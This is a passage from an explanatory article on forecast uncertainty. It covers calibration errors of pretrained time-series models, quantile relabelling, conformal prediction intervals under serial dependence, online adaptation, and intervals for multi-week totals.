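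The study also reports that ARIMA was much worse calibrated than the pretrained models, with intervals far too wide, but this comparison is unreliable. On simulated white noise, ARIMA's point forecasts were the most accurate, but its intervals were on average twice as wide as the spread of the data. A model fitted to more than a thousand values of white noise estimates the noise's standard deviation to within a few percent, so the extra width probably comes from how the researchers computed the intervals. The good results for the pretrained models don't depend on this comparison.

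*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a larger study, tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. Calibration error was 40% higher on average when measured at each forecast step separately than when pooled across steps. Pooling can hide intervals that are too wide at early steps and too narrow at later ones. For example, an 80% interval that covers 90% of outcomes at one step and 70% at another has perfect pooled coverage. Measured step by step, the error rose from 5.0 to 8.0 points for TiRex and from 7.4 to 10.1 for TimesFM-2.5. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

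Errors also depended on what the model was forecasting. When the small version of Moirai predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Its forecasts of high values were too high, but this did not show up in the average because errors elsewhere went in the opposite direction.

One simple remedy is to relabel the quantiles. If only 80% of past outcomes fell below a model's 90% quantile, the user takes a higher quantile and labels that 90%. On daily Seattle traffic, relabelling based on the earliest forecasts raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals on later forecasts from 77% to 91%. Across models, it cut the pooled error by 37% but the step-by-step error by only 19%. A single relabelling widens or narrows the intervals at every step, so if they are too wide at early steps and too narrow at late ones, correcting one problem worsens the other.

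### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors, without assuming that the model is correct or that the noise is normally distributed. In the basic version, the forecaster sets aside some past periods, forecasts them and sorts the absolute errors. With 99 errors, a 90% interval uses the 90th smallest. If that error is 6 and the forecast is 107, the interval runs from 101 to 113.

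The guarantee holds if the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error is at least 90%. A bad model produces wide intervals, but they still have the right coverage. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that time series violate exchangeability because their values depend on each other and their behaviour can change.

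The loss is often small if the series depends only on its recent past. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) proves that the unmodified method has nearly the right coverage when the model's memory is short compared with the number of past errors and the dependence is weak. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) bounds the shortfall in coverage by a quantity that is smaller when dependence on the past fades faster. These results don't cover lasting changes in the series. If the noise doubles next month, intervals based on last year's errors will be too narrow, regardless of the autocorrelation.

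Online adaptation, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the interval after every outcome so that it responds to changes in the data. For 90% intervals, the forecaster might lower the allowed share of misses by 4.5 percentage points after each miss and raise it by 0.5 points after each hit, so one miss balances nine hits. Over a long enough period, average coverage approaches 90% for any sequence of outcomes. But the intervals can be very wide in some weeks and very narrow in others, so someone making a decision about a particular week cannot rely on the 90% figure.

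Dependence also makes coverage harder to check. If misses were independent, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval over 100 periods would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, so measured coverage of 80% would be strong evidence of a fault. If misses come in runs, and the 100 periods carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the standard error is 6 points and 80% is not very unusual. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) derives the distribution of measured coverage under dependence, which lets a user test whether a shortfall is larger than chance would explain. It also shows that this distribution may not be close to normal when memory is very long.

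Like quantiles, conformal intervals for single steps leave the correlation between steps unspecified. But a forecaster can apply the method directly to totals, by forecasting past three-week totals and using the errors to set the interval. Those errors already reflect the correlation between weeks. For stock control, Saoud and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the variance of past errors in the total instead of calculating it from single-step errors. In their simulations and on data from a US retailer, this gave better service levels than adding the variances of the steps or multiplying the one-step variance.

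This works for any network, including one that returns only one number per step, but it needs a long history. A year of weekly data contains 50 overlapping three-week totals but only 17 that don't overlap. The forecaster also has to repeat the process for a two-week total or a monthly peak, whereas an ARIMA model's weights, or a set of sampled paths, can be used for all of these.
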